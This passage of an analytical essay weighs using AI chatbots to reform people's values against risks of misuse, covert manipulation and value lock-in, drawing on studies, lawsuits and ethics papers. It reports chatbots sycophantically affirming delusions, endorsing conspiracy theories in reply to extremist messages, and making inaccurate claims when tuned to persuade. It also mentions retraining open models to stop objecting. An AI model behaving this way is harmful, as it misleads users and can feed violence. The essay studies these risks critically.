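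Arya, a chatbot from the company Gab, gave 162 high-risk replies out of 180. Among mainstream chatbots, about one reply in 30 was high-risk, so someone who sends 100 such messages could expect about three. The mainstream models' average risk score rose from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale as a conversation went on, and they did not become noticeably firmer when the messages grew more extreme. Companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends or partners, were more likely than general-purpose ones to offer uncritical sympathy.

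High-risk replies more often endorsed conspiracy theories than directly encouraged violence. AI seems to promote such theories about as effectively as it countered them in the debunking trials. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI argued for or against theories that 3,996 Americans were unsure about. It could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for a conspiracy. Instructing the models to say only what was accurate made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

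Dukić and colleagues studied replies to messages that researchers had written, so their report cannot show that a chatbot radicalised anyone. The only evidence of that comes from individual cases. In *You Talkin’ to Me?*, Allen (2025) discusses a young man in England who came to believe in 2021 that his AI girlfriend was an angel and that he was destined to kill the Queen. French authorities accused a teenager of planning a jihadist attack, and he said that ChatGPT had helped radicalise him. In Connecticut, a man killed his mother because he thought she was spying on him, a delusion his chatbot had allegedly encouraged.

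Courts are now considering several such claims. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) reports that 30 new lawsuits after a school massacre in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, brought the total of consumer-harm cases against the company to more than 50.

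These are mostly allegations, and some would be hard to prove even with complete transcripts. More than a billion people use chatbots, so some murderers would be among them even if chatbots had no effect on violence. Several of the people in Allen's cases were also mentally ill, and might have found confirmation of their delusions elsewhere. Allen mentions the man who shot Ronald Reagan after becoming obsessed with the film *Taxi Driver*. He stresses that violence linked to chatbots is very rare, but thinks a chatbot is more likely than a film to contribute to violence, because it adapts to users and may agree with whatever they imagine. AI's known tendency towards sycophancy makes this plausible.

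### Who would use the tool

The people in the conspiracy trials had agreed to take a survey for money, and the researchers chose the AI they talked to, whereas someone planning an attack can choose for himself. Costello and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they had not tested people active in conspiracy groups, and thought it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot. In Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024), the psychologist Robbie Sutton predicts that conspiracy theories about debunking chatbots will scare believers away.

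Some of the paid volunteers avoided the argument too. In the Trump trial, 32 of the people assigned to argue with AI about the shooting dropped out, compared with 3 of those assigned to chat about cats and dogs. The first group was about twice as large, but that explains only a small part of the difference. Those who dropped out gave up their payment. Someone planning to kill people has no payment to lose and can close the window as soon as the chatbot disagrees with him.

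If one company's model objects to his views, he can also switch to one like Arya. Or he can download a model whose weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public, then run it on his own computer and retrain it to stop objecting. No company will see what he writes to it. The model he switches to may be weaker, and so less useful for planning a difficult attack. But he could take technical questions to a stronger model without mentioning his purpose, and discuss his grievances only with the one that agrees with him.

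Suppose that 5 per cent of dangerous people use a tool meant to change their minds, and that it succeeds with 20 per cent of those users. The number of dangerous people then falls by

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1 per cent.

Out of 8,000 dangerous people, 400 would use the tool and 80 of those would change their minds, leaving 7,920 still dangerous. If successful attacks are rare, this would reduce the risk by about 1 per cent. In the reconstruction of Bostrom's estimate, which assumes a weapon that is easy to use, it would reduce the risk by only about 0.1 per cent.

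Both inputs are invented, but 20 per cent is generous. In the first conspiracy experiment, the AI moved about a quarter of believers across the midpoint of the scale, and deciding that a theory is probably false is much easier than abandoning a plan one has spent years on. Even if the tool changed the mind of everyone who used it, the number would fall by only 5 per cent, because the other 95 per cent would never have talked to it.

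The real reduction could also be smaller than 1 per cent. People who already have doubts are the most likely to try a chatbot that challenges them, and the most likely to have turned away from violence without it. If half of the 80 would have changed their minds anyway, the tool dissuaded only 40. Chatbots that flatter their users might also make some people dangerous. Suppose a million people sympathise with mass violence but would not otherwise take part, and flattery from chatbots makes one in 10,000 of them willing to. That would add 100 dangerous people, more than the tool dissuaded.

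### Reaching people earlier

A supporter of AI-assisted moral improvement could reply that this calculation starts too late, because many future attackers use ordinary chatbots for homework or company long before they decide to commit mass murder. If a widely used chatbot reached half of the people who were beginning to be drawn to violence and turned away 10 per cent of those it reached, the number who later became dangerous would fall by 5 per cent. That is five times the reduction in the first example, even though the chatbot is only half as persuasive. This estimate assumes that future attackers respond like everyone else in the group. If the chatbot mostly dissuades people who would have lost interest anyway, the number who become dangerous might hardly change.

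The evidence on whether people are easier to persuade at an early stage is mixed. The conspiracy conversations had less effect on people for whom the theory was extremely important and on the most antisemitic participants, as we would expect if commitment makes people resistant. But the AI reduced belief in days-old theories about the Trump and Kirk shootings by about 7 points, much less than it did with older theories, possibly because it had fewer facts to work with. In the Kirk trial, the strongest believers changed slightly more than the others.

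The reply is more convincing when it rests on what people already tell chatbots. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI knew from the chief suspect's ChatGPT use that she was planning the Tumbler Ridge attack. If that is true, a future attacker was talking to a mainstream chatbot while there was still time to stop her. The former jihadists who used Aldous were also willing to confide in a machine, although they had much less to hide by then.

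A chatbot in that position could do more than refuse to help. Dukić and colleagues tested ten chatbots and found that only Anthropic's Claude consistently calmed the conversation down while recognising where it might be leading. They recommend exploring chatbots as a means of prevention, with human involvement and independent evaluation. Nobody has yet shown that a reply like Claude's makes a real user less likely to hurt anyone. Still, a company can train its model to respond this way without having to persuade dangerous people to download anything new, which avoids part of the selection problem.

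False alarms also do less harm when the response is a conversation. Blasiak notes that automated systems for finding people at risk produce many of them. Suppose that 1,000 of a chatbot's billion users are dangerous, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. It would flag 900 dangerous people and about a million harmless ones. Police could not visit a million homes, but a chatbot could ask every flagged user what they meant and challenge any talk of violence. Many would find this irritating, and a few might leave for a model that didn't do it.

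When someone describes a definite plan, though, warning others may matter more than changing his mind. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of a "conscious decision" not to alert the authorities. A warning can stop an attacker who would never have listened to an argument, but only if he has confided in a chatbot that a company monitors. If companies report more threats, people planning attacks may learn to hide their plans or move to a private model, where a company can neither warn the police nor have its chatbot try to dissuade them.

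## Freedom, consent and manipulation

Voluntary tools miss the people who most need them, because an attacker can ignore an AI adviser, switch to another chatbot, or keep his plans to himself. A compulsory or hidden tool would not have this weakness, but it would have to be used on everyone, because nobody knows who the attackers are. It would interfere with the freedom of billions of harmless people by taking away their choice about whether to use it.

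### The case for compulsion

In their 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu wrote that safe moral enhancements should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who should take them are the least likely to want them. The bioethicist Richard Gibson, in *Too Clever for Our Own Good?* (2022), compares this reasoning to refusing a game of Russian roulette. On this reasoning, even a tiny remaining risk of losing everything is too large, so nobody can be exempt.

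Persson and Savulescu are right about who would volunteer, and most people accept compulsion in some emergencies, such as quarantine. But their argument requires a treatment that is safe, effective and necessary, and no existing method is close to meeting those conditions. Treating the potential loss as unlimited also justifies too much, because it would equally support compulsory surveillance, a ban on biology, or any other measure with a small chance of helping. As Gibson points out, getting every government to agree to such a programme is practically impossible. The ruler of an aggressive state could exempt himself and his army.

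Ćirković and the bioethicist Vojin Rakić observe in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement* (2016) that Persson and Savulescu have since stopped taking a firm position on compulsion.

### The freedom to fall

Harris takes his objection from *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks people's freedom lies in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it, and that a treatment that closed this gap would abolish virtue along with vice, since "there is no virtue in doing what you must". He does not object to making people better through upbringing, education or wide reading. Racial prejudice, for example, usually rests on false beliefs, which teachers can correct. He doubts that a drug could remove an aversion to other races without also weakening the aversion people should feel towards someone who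 tortures those they love.

Persson and Savulescu reply that enhancement leaves people free on either of the main views of free will. If people can be free even when prior causes fully determine their choices, enhancement only makes them choose what they think good more often, as a very good person already does. If freedom instead requires that nothing fully determines a choice, no treatment can fully determine it either, so people remain free to do wrong. They add that women are on average more sympathetic than men, and that nobody thinks women are less free.

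This is a good answer to Harris when a treatment only strengthens someone's motives. A man who has become kinder can still commit murder, although he is less likely to want to. But the answer weakens the case for compulsion, because a treatment that leaves people able to choose mass murder cannot guarantee that nobody will choose it. Harris (2016) makes this point in *Moral Blindness*, writing that Persson and Savulescu began by wanting to ensure that no one would cause a catastrophe and now speak only of improving people's motivation.

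### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson also imagined a case in which people do lose the freedom to do great wrong. The God Machine is a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. It acts only when somebody is about to decide to commit a crime like murder, torture or rape, and makes them change their mind or forget the idea. People can still commit petty theft and tax evasion. They do not expect anyone to build the machine, and they do not call it moral enhancement, because it improves nobody's motives. They use it to ask what people would lose if it existed.

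They think most people would lose very little. The machine would never intervene in the life of someone who never considers murder. She would be kind for the same reasons as before, so it would be odd to give her less credit for it. They compare her to someone who stays in a room because she wants to, unaware that the door is locked. She cannot leave, but she still stays freely. They hold that when the machine does intervene, the victim's life matters more than the would-be killer's freedom. The philosopher David DeGrazia, quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, similarly warns that "we should not exaggerate the value of freedom".

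Harris answers that people can lose a freedom they never try to use. If a government secretly cancels your passport, it has wronged you even if you never travel. Some seriously ill people keep enough painkillers to end their lives and find the choice reassuring. A machine that swapped the pills for sugar would take that choice from them, even if they died naturally.

*Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* notes that Harris is inconsistent about why the freedom to fall matters, sometimes tying it to virtue and sometimes to autonomy. The locked room example is a good reply to the argument from virtue, because people who never need to be stopped are not being forced to do good. Autonomy is better defended by the passport example, though it is hard to believe that the freedom to torture a child outweighs what the child would suffer.

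A more serious worry is who would control the God Machine, which Rakić and Ćirković call a "police machine". *Better living through chemistry* applies the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree when someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that power is never used. On this view, the machine would make people unfree without ever intervening. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine's list of forbidden acts. But they would make some entries permanent, and the machine would change the minds of members about to vote to remove one. Nobody could then correct a mistake in those entries.

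An AI adviser that users can ignore takes away none of these freedoms. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to culture a deadly virus removes one means of doing wrong, as a locked laboratory does, without altering the user's thoughts. The freedom objection is much stronger against a tool that changes what people want without their knowledge.

### The case for secrecy

In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, the bioethicist Parker Crutchfield argues that if moral bioenhancement ought to be compulsory, it ought also to be secret. He assumes that the treatment is safe, effective and necessary to prevent ultimate harm. He treats it as a public health measure and compares an open programme with a hidden one, which might put a drug in the water supply or add it to childhood vaccines.

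The hidden programme would reach more people, because nobody can refuse a treatment they don't know about. It would not need fines or prison for those who refused, and the rich could not buy their way out. Crutchfield concedes that an open programme would be more transparent and probably better for trust and solidarity, but he gives these values less weight. He also thinks the hidden programme damages autonomy less, because people who know that a treatment gave them their new values will find it hard to accept those values as their own.

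He is probably right that secrecy would raise the number of people treated. His claim about liberty is much weaker, because removing the penalty for refusing does not make people freer if it also removes the chance to refuse. By the same reasoning, a government that secretly took money from every bank account would respect property more than one that collected taxes, since it would never have to prosecute anyone for not paying. His claim about autonomy has a similar flaw, since people would accept the new values as their own only because someone had hidden a fact that most of them would want to know.

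Secrecy would also make it harder to check that the treatment was safe and effective, as Crutchfield assumes. Doctors could not connect a side effect with a drug they did not know their patients were taking. The secret might also get out. If only 100 people knew about the programme, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it in any year, the chance of it staying secret for 20 years would be 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 14 per cent. Crutchfield accepts that exposure might destroy enough trust to destabilise a society. He suggests that administrators who had taken the treatment might be better at keeping the secret, but their stronger consciences might equally make them feel obliged to reveal it.

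In *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019), Crutchfield defends his view against Zambrano, who argued that a hidden programme would harm autonomy more than an open one. But Crutchfield also says that his argument "cuts both ways". Anyone who is sure that secret enhancement is wrong can use the argument to reject compulsory enhancement too, and that seems the more reasonable conclusion.

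A company could run a hidden programme with AI far more easily than a government could with drugs. The company would only have to change a chatbot's instructions, and a slight slant in millions of private conversations would be harder to detect than a drug in tap water.

### Leaving it to volunteers

Rakić and Ćirković reject both compulsion and secrecy. They think humanity is heading for one of three futures: extinction, a totalitarian state that prevents extinction by controlling everyone, or a world of people who have chosen to become morally better. Stopping someone from making a pathogen in a basement seems to require drastic surveillance, and they fear that a regime with such powers would be very hard to remove. They also see freedom as part of what makes human life worth saving, so a programme that abolished it would itself do some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

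This is a good reason not to put survival above everything else. Voluntary enhancement also has the practical advantage that people can stop if it goes wrong. But Rakić and Ćirković do not explain how volunteers would protect the world from someone who refuses. Gibson's partial answer is that people learn their attitudes from those around them, so if most people volunteered, the rest might improve too. That could happen among neighbours and voters, but it is less likely for someone whose only company is an extremist group.

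Rakić and Ćirković also weaken their own defence of freedom. They hope for "post-persons" with better moral judgement and conduct than ours, and argue that such beings would be justified if they decided to wipe out ordinary humans. This follows only because they define post-persons as morally superior. Nobody could safely assume that any real group met that definition, and a plan to kill everyone else would make the assumption even less safe.

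Voluntary tools are more promising for people who want to behave well but fear they won't. In *Reply to Commentaries*, Savulescu, Douglas and Persson argue that a treatment can preserve someone's autonomy even while restricting her freedom to do wrong. They say this is most plausible when she chooses the treatment herself and it weakens a desire that was interfering with her self-control. A president who knows she has a bad temper could instruct her AI adviser, when things are calm, to challenge her during a crisis. She might resent it at the time, but she would be following her own earlier decision. Most leaders who could start a war by accident might agree to this, but a committed mass killer would not.

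### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Education changes people's values too, often before they are old enough to consent, and Harris welcomes it. Influence of this kind is manipulation only if it bypasses or exploits their reasoning. That can be hard to see in a transcript, but four questions help:

1. Does the user know what the tool is trying to change?
2. Does it influence her by giving her relevant reasons?
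3. Would she endorse the change on reflection, knowing how it happened?
4. Could the same method push the opposite view equally well?

The second question comes closest to the definition, and the others help to check the answer. The third needs care, because a successful manipulator may change the values by which the user would judge him. Members of a cult, for example, often approve of how it recruited them. So it is better to ask whether the user would have agreed to the method beforehand, or whether she still approves after hearing the other side. Crutchfield believes that people who discovered they had been enhanced would lose the benefits. A good argument can still persuade people who learn that it was used on purpose, because that doesn't make it any less sound.

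The fourth question is whether a method works better for the side with the better case. Factual argument does fairly well on this test, since Costello and colleagues found that AI became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when it had to be accurate. Moral questions are harder because there may be good reasons on both sides. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, AI moved people towards either of two opposing principles about equally well. Failing this test is therefore a warning sign of manipulation but does not prove it.

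A content-directed tool can avoid manipulation. The animal charity's chatbot that argues against eating meat passes the first question if its first message explains this aim. It would fail if the charity presented it as a neutral source of nutrition advice, as Teng and colleagues did when they presented their chatbot as a neutral ethics coach. It passes the second question if it relies on accurate descriptions of farms and arguments about suffering, but not if it pretends to be lonely or invents a figure for how many of the visitor's neighbours have given up meat. A visitor who later read its instructions might well think it had treated her fairly. Only an experiment could show whether a meat company's chatbot would do as well using the same method.

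CONSIDER, the process-directed tool that argues against its user, does better on the first question, because she asks for an opponent and gets one. Its method works against any opinion, but its designers don't count a change of mind as a success, so they have little reason to exploit this. On the second question, the tool could still mislead her, because if it argued badly, she might come away more confident than she should be.

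A tool can also fail the first question when nobody intended to influence the user. Rahman and colleagues' "thinking partners", for example, moved people's stated values towards ambition and status. The companies had no such aim to disclose, so someone has to measure how a tool affects people even when its makers are honest.

### More persuasive and less accurate

A tool that gives reasons may still give bad ones, especially if its makers train it to change as many minds as possible. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science*, reports three experiments in which 19 language models discussed politics with 76,977 adults in the UK, arguing for assigned positions on 707 issues. The researchers used AI to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, after checking that its ratings agreed well with those of professional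 fact-checkers.

Of the eight strategies tested, telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Adapting the argument to the individual user added less than one point. Facts are the kind of thing that should change people's minds, but when one version of GPT-4o was told to use them, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

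The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Opinions would move by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Such a conversation contained an average of 22.5 checkable claims, 30 per cent of them inaccurate. The average persuasive conversation in the study had 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. A user of the most persuasive system would therefore hear almost seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

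The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that models may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker material. If so, developers could remove many of the errors without making the models much less persuasive. One training method raised the share of accurate claims by almost five percentage points with no detectable change in persuasiveness.

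The newest models in the study date from the first half of 2025, so current ones may make fewer mistakes. But a company that judged its moral adviser only by how many people it changed would have no reason to look for mistakes. Users would have trouble finding them too, since the conversations lasted about nine minutes, which is hardly enough time to check 20 claims. Even a perfectly accurate adviser can mislead people if it leaves out facts that support the other side.

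### Whether disclosure protects people

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, studied how people react when they know someone wants to change their minds. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK to think of an issue they cared about and imagine that a campaign on the other side wanted to talk to them. Each participant was told that the campaign wanted either to inform or to persuade them, and that they would talk with either a person or an AI chatbot. The table shows how much the persuasive aim and the use of AI each changed the average answer on seven-point scales.

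| | Persuasive aim, US | Persuasive aim, UK | AI chatbot, US | AI chatbot, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feels like a threat to freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Is acceptable | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Willing to take part | −0.18 | −0.23 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

People clearly resented both the use of a chatbot and the aim to persuade, and they thought worse of the organisations responsible. However, the chatbot made no detectable difference to their willingness to take part, and the persuasive aim made only a small one, which was not statistically significant in the United States. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected a chatbot to make persuasion seem even worse, but found no sign of this. Nobody in the study had an actual conversation, so the study cannot show what people would do. People may also be less hostile to a moral adviser than to a political opponent.

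These results give an organisation that wants to change people's values a reason to hide its aim. If it disclosed the aim, people would trust it less and the tool might also be less effective. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite earlier research in which people who knew that a message was meant to persuade them were harder to persuade. Disclosure still benefits users, because it gives them a chance to be sceptical.

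How much disclosure protects a user depends on what she learns from it. A label saying that she is talking to AI is nearly useless if she has just opened a chatbot, and it does not tell her what the chatbot is meant to make her believe. A clear statement of the chatbot's aim is much better, because she can then leave, discount what it says or look for the opposing case. But she still will not know which of its claims are false, or whether it has a slant that its makers have not noticed. Independent researchers could find both by measuring which way a chatbot shifts its users' views and how often it misinforms them.

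### What the rules allow

The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of AI manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. For it to apply, the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Another part of the Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

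The companies' own rules are broader but not legally binding. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not by exploiting their biases or psychological weaknesses. It also asks Claude to protect people's ability to reason for themselves and, because it talks with so many people, to be careful about promoting its own views.

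OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which the company reorganised around five values in October 2026. One is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and models should now support it by default. In an earlier version, reproduced by the website CSDN, OpenAI promised not to let anyone use its models for large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the new document is similar in substance to the old one.

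OpenAI also writes, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously. It argues that if models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

All of these rules would probably permit a Socratic coach that people choose to use, and OpenAI's description of human agency comes close to recommending one. They would probably also permit the animal charity's chatbot if it was honest about the facts and its aim, because the charity, not the model, would have chosen the cause. A company that secretly made its general chatbot nudge everyone towards, say, greater concern for future generations would break the principles that both companies have published.

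It is less clear that the company would be breaking European law. A regulator would have to show that the nudging was deceptive, that it had changed people's decisions and that significant harm was likely, and caring a little more about one's descendants hardly seems harmful. The ban may therefore offer least protection against a hidden programme meant to do good, which is the kind Crutchfield had in mind. The clearest prohibitions on such a programme are in documents that the companies wrote themselves and can revise, as both did in 2026.

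## Whether AI that shapes values would fix today's mistakes in place

A company can rewrite its chatbot's instructions in a day, but reversing a change in what a billion people care about would be much harder, because they might see nothing wrong with their new values. In the extreme case, which MacAskill calls value lock-in, one set of values becomes almost permanent.

In his account, which Persson and Savulescu discuss in their reply to him, values tend to start out flexible and become rigid. Early Christian communities could have taken various attitudes to infanticide or male circumcision, but once they settled on one, it hardly changed for well over a thousand years. If the dominant values of the eighteenth century had become permanent, we would still have slavery. Many people who held those values saw nothing wrong with them, and we can't be sure we are any better at spotting our own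 mistakes.

Value lock-in could therefore be a catastrophe even if nobody died, because it could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. How bad it would be depends partly on how many ways there are for the future to go well. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares a mostly great future to a small, distant island. If that is right, locking in today's values would almost certainly prevent humanity from reaching such a future. If many different futures would instead be about equally good, lock-in is less worrying, as long as the locked-in values are decent.

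MacAskill argues that people have to lock in a few institutions and ideas, such as tolerance, to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He calls this the lock-in paradox. Persson and Savulescu reply that a tolerant society gives intolerant movements room to grow, and one of them might win and impose its values for good. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin in February 2026, MacAskill took the American Constitutional Convention as a model because it fixed a way of making decisions and left room for experiment. The constitution it produced also protected the slave trade until 1808 and barred amending that protection any earlier. But Americans could amend most of the rest, and they abolished slavery by amendment in 1865, after a civil war.

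### From advice to lock-in

Suppose a popular chatbot slightly favours economic growth over protecting wild places. Millions of people with no firm view ask it about related questions, and most of them move a little towards its position. They then write articles and posts that reflect their new opinion, and give higher ratings to answers that agree with it. The company trains its next model on this writing and these ratings, so the new model favours growth more strongly than the old one. Eventually a government that likes these values takes control of the company and stops anyone from training a model with different ones.

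Nobody has to intend the outcome until the last step, but any step could fail. Users might resist the advice or move in different directions, the company might correct the slant, and competitors or courts might keep the government out.

### Whether a shared adviser makes people alike

Several experiments suggest that people who use AI produce more similar work. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, a 2026 paper, summarises one in which ChatGPT made stories individually more creative but less varied as a group. In another, people who brainstormed with a language model came up with less varied ideas than people who worked without one.

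Programs can be worded alike and still use different ideas, though. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) compared the wording and methods of 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. The wording became more alike after ChatGPT appeared. For example, many programs include an arbitrary number called a random seed, and programmers have long liked to use 42, a joke from a comic novel. By May 2026, 92 per cent of the programs with a seed used 42. But the methods people used to solve the problems stayed as varied as before.

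Burtch attributes this to contestants choosing the method themselves and leaving details like the seed to AI, so only the choices they delegate converge. But methods were also slightly more alike in contests where more of the code seemed to come from AI. Kaggle also rewards people for finding a better method than everyone else, and there is no similar reward for holding an unusual moral view. Someone who asks a chatbot what to think about a subject she has never considered delegates the method as well as the wording.

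*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) studied choices directly, including moral ones. In the study, 1,500 Americans each made ten of 30 decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and before some of the decisions they talked to AI for about three minutes. The AI raised 63 per cent more arguments for the user's side than against it. Even so, it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations between people who had leaned in opposite directions, compared with people who decided without AI. The effect was about the same for moral decisions as for others. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82 per cent of whom had expected AI to widen the gap.

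Some of this convergence is welcome, because the AI made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer, and people who learn the same facts should agree more. The experiment measured decisions made minutes after a chat, so it cannot show a lasting change in values. But when the researchers made the AI more sycophantic, the gap narrowed less. A company that removed flattery from its moral adviser, because flattery stops people from seeing their faults, might therefore make its users more alike.

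The effect may also miss the people who matter most for misuse risk. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked with chatbots that argued from political values. Moderate, open-minded people seemed easiest to persuade, and the conversations suggested that people with more extreme views might become entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them. If this is generally true, a shared adviser could make most people's values more alike without changing the fanatics, which would create much of the danger of lock-in while doing little to reduce misuse risk.

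### Whether models and users reinforce each other

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems and their users could make each other confident in false beliefs. In the paper's mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making her own imperfect observations. In every round, the AI combines everyone's current beliefs, and each person combines the AI's answer with her own observations. She treats that answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what she told the AI earlier, so she counts her own evidence twice and passes the result back to the AI.

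Let *N* be the number of people plus the AI. The AI discounts each person's confidence by a factor λ₁, and each person discounts the AI's confidence by a factor λ₂. Every trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this number is 1 or less, new observations eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is greater than 1, the weight of repeated old evidence grows faster than new evidence can arrive, and the group becomes certain of a false answer. With 100 people and both factors at 0.2, the number is 4, so after ten round trips the group gives its earliest evidence about a million times its proper weight.

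Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, since with 100 people both factors only have to exceed 0.1. However, whether it is met depends a lot on how the AI combines opinions. If a company trained its model on the average of its users' views and gave that average no more weight than one person's view, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1). The formula would then reduce to λ₂, which is below 1, and so too low for lock-in, as long as people trust the AI less than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that fact-checking and knowledge AI gains independently of people would work against lock-in.

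They then had 100 copies of a small language model play people with opinions on four subjects, including population decline. The copies consulted an "authority" whose only information came from the copies themselves. On all four subjects, their opinions converged near one end of the scale. This is more an illustration of the idea than a test of it, because a language model told to trust an authority is probably more likely to defer than a person is.

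The real-world evidence comes from about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5. On all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, the trend turned downwards. In a further analysis of the most active users, all six measures of variety trended down after new versions arrived, but only two did so to a statistically significant degree.

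Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain what caused the drops. People might use a new version for different things. The measure also seems to capture people's choice of subjects more than their opinions. Two people on opposite sides of the abortion debate would mention many of the same concepts, so a society could discuss fewer moral subjects and still disagree about them as much as before.

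### Who would control the models

MacAskill told Wiblin that people will hand more and more decisions to AI systems that have a lot of discretion, and that a handful of companies currently decide how the systems use that discretion. The experiment in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* showed that whoever writes a chatbot's instructions can also choose which way it shifts people's moral values.

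Rulers who controlled AI could also stop depending on people who might refuse their orders. Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* gives the example of the 1991 Soviet coup, whose plotters ordered special forces to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and his allies were sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and police, they would refuse such an order only if somebody had trained them to. Tyrants' successors have also often reversed their policies, but a tyrant could instruct AI systems to keep enforcing his values after his death. No ruler has yet used AI in these ways, so the argument relies on historical comparisons.

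Forethought considers the objection that competition will keep companies from shaping anyone's values much. Customers can abandon a chatbot that lectures them, and determined users can alter a model or ignore its advice. Forethought replies that markets put little pressure on how AI behaves in rare events such as coups, and that people's expectations of AI will depend on the systems they used first. Competition probably limits what one company can do while its customers can go elsewhere, but it offers much less protection against a government that controls all the companies.

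### Which values would lock in

Persson and Savulescu agree with MacAskill that values could become locked in, but doubt that this could happen to the values most useful for preventing catastrophe. They think concern for the distant future is unlikely to become a leading ideal worldwide unless people are first morally enhanced. The ideal is abstract and involves people nobody alive today will meet, and MacAskill himself took a long time to accept it.

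This is some comfort to anyone who fears that a company could easily impose an ambitious morality on the world. But it makes lock-in more worrying in another way, because if demanding, impartial values are hard to spread, the values most likely to become permanent are those that fit the partialities people already have, such as loyalty to their own country. An AI company that wanted to please its users would have little reason to resist those values.

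### The value of disagreement

The philosopher Amélie Rorty argued in *The Advantages of Moral Diversity* (1992) that living among others with different values benefits people both practically and morally. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* examines how much diversity would be best if a limited number of "powerholders" controlled the future. A few are "bodhisattvas", who devote themselves to the right values, and a few are "rivals", who want the same resources for something incompatible. The rest care little about distant parts of the universe, so the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the resources there. With *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the future achieves *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its possible value.

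Forethought adds "destroyers", any one of whom would reduce the value to zero. The table applies Forethought's formula, assuming that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, one in 10,000 is a rival and, in the last column, one in 100,000 is a destroyer.

| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
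| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | almost 0% |

A small group will probably include nobody who cares enough about the right values, but a very large one will almost certainly include someone who would destroy everything. Forethought estimates that the best group size is between 10,000 and a million people, but suspects the true figure is higher, partly because its models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power. The assumed rates of both kinds of people are guesses, and Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could destroy everything. Still, the model shows why people worried about lock-in can want to protect unusual values while people worried about misuse fear some of those who hold them.

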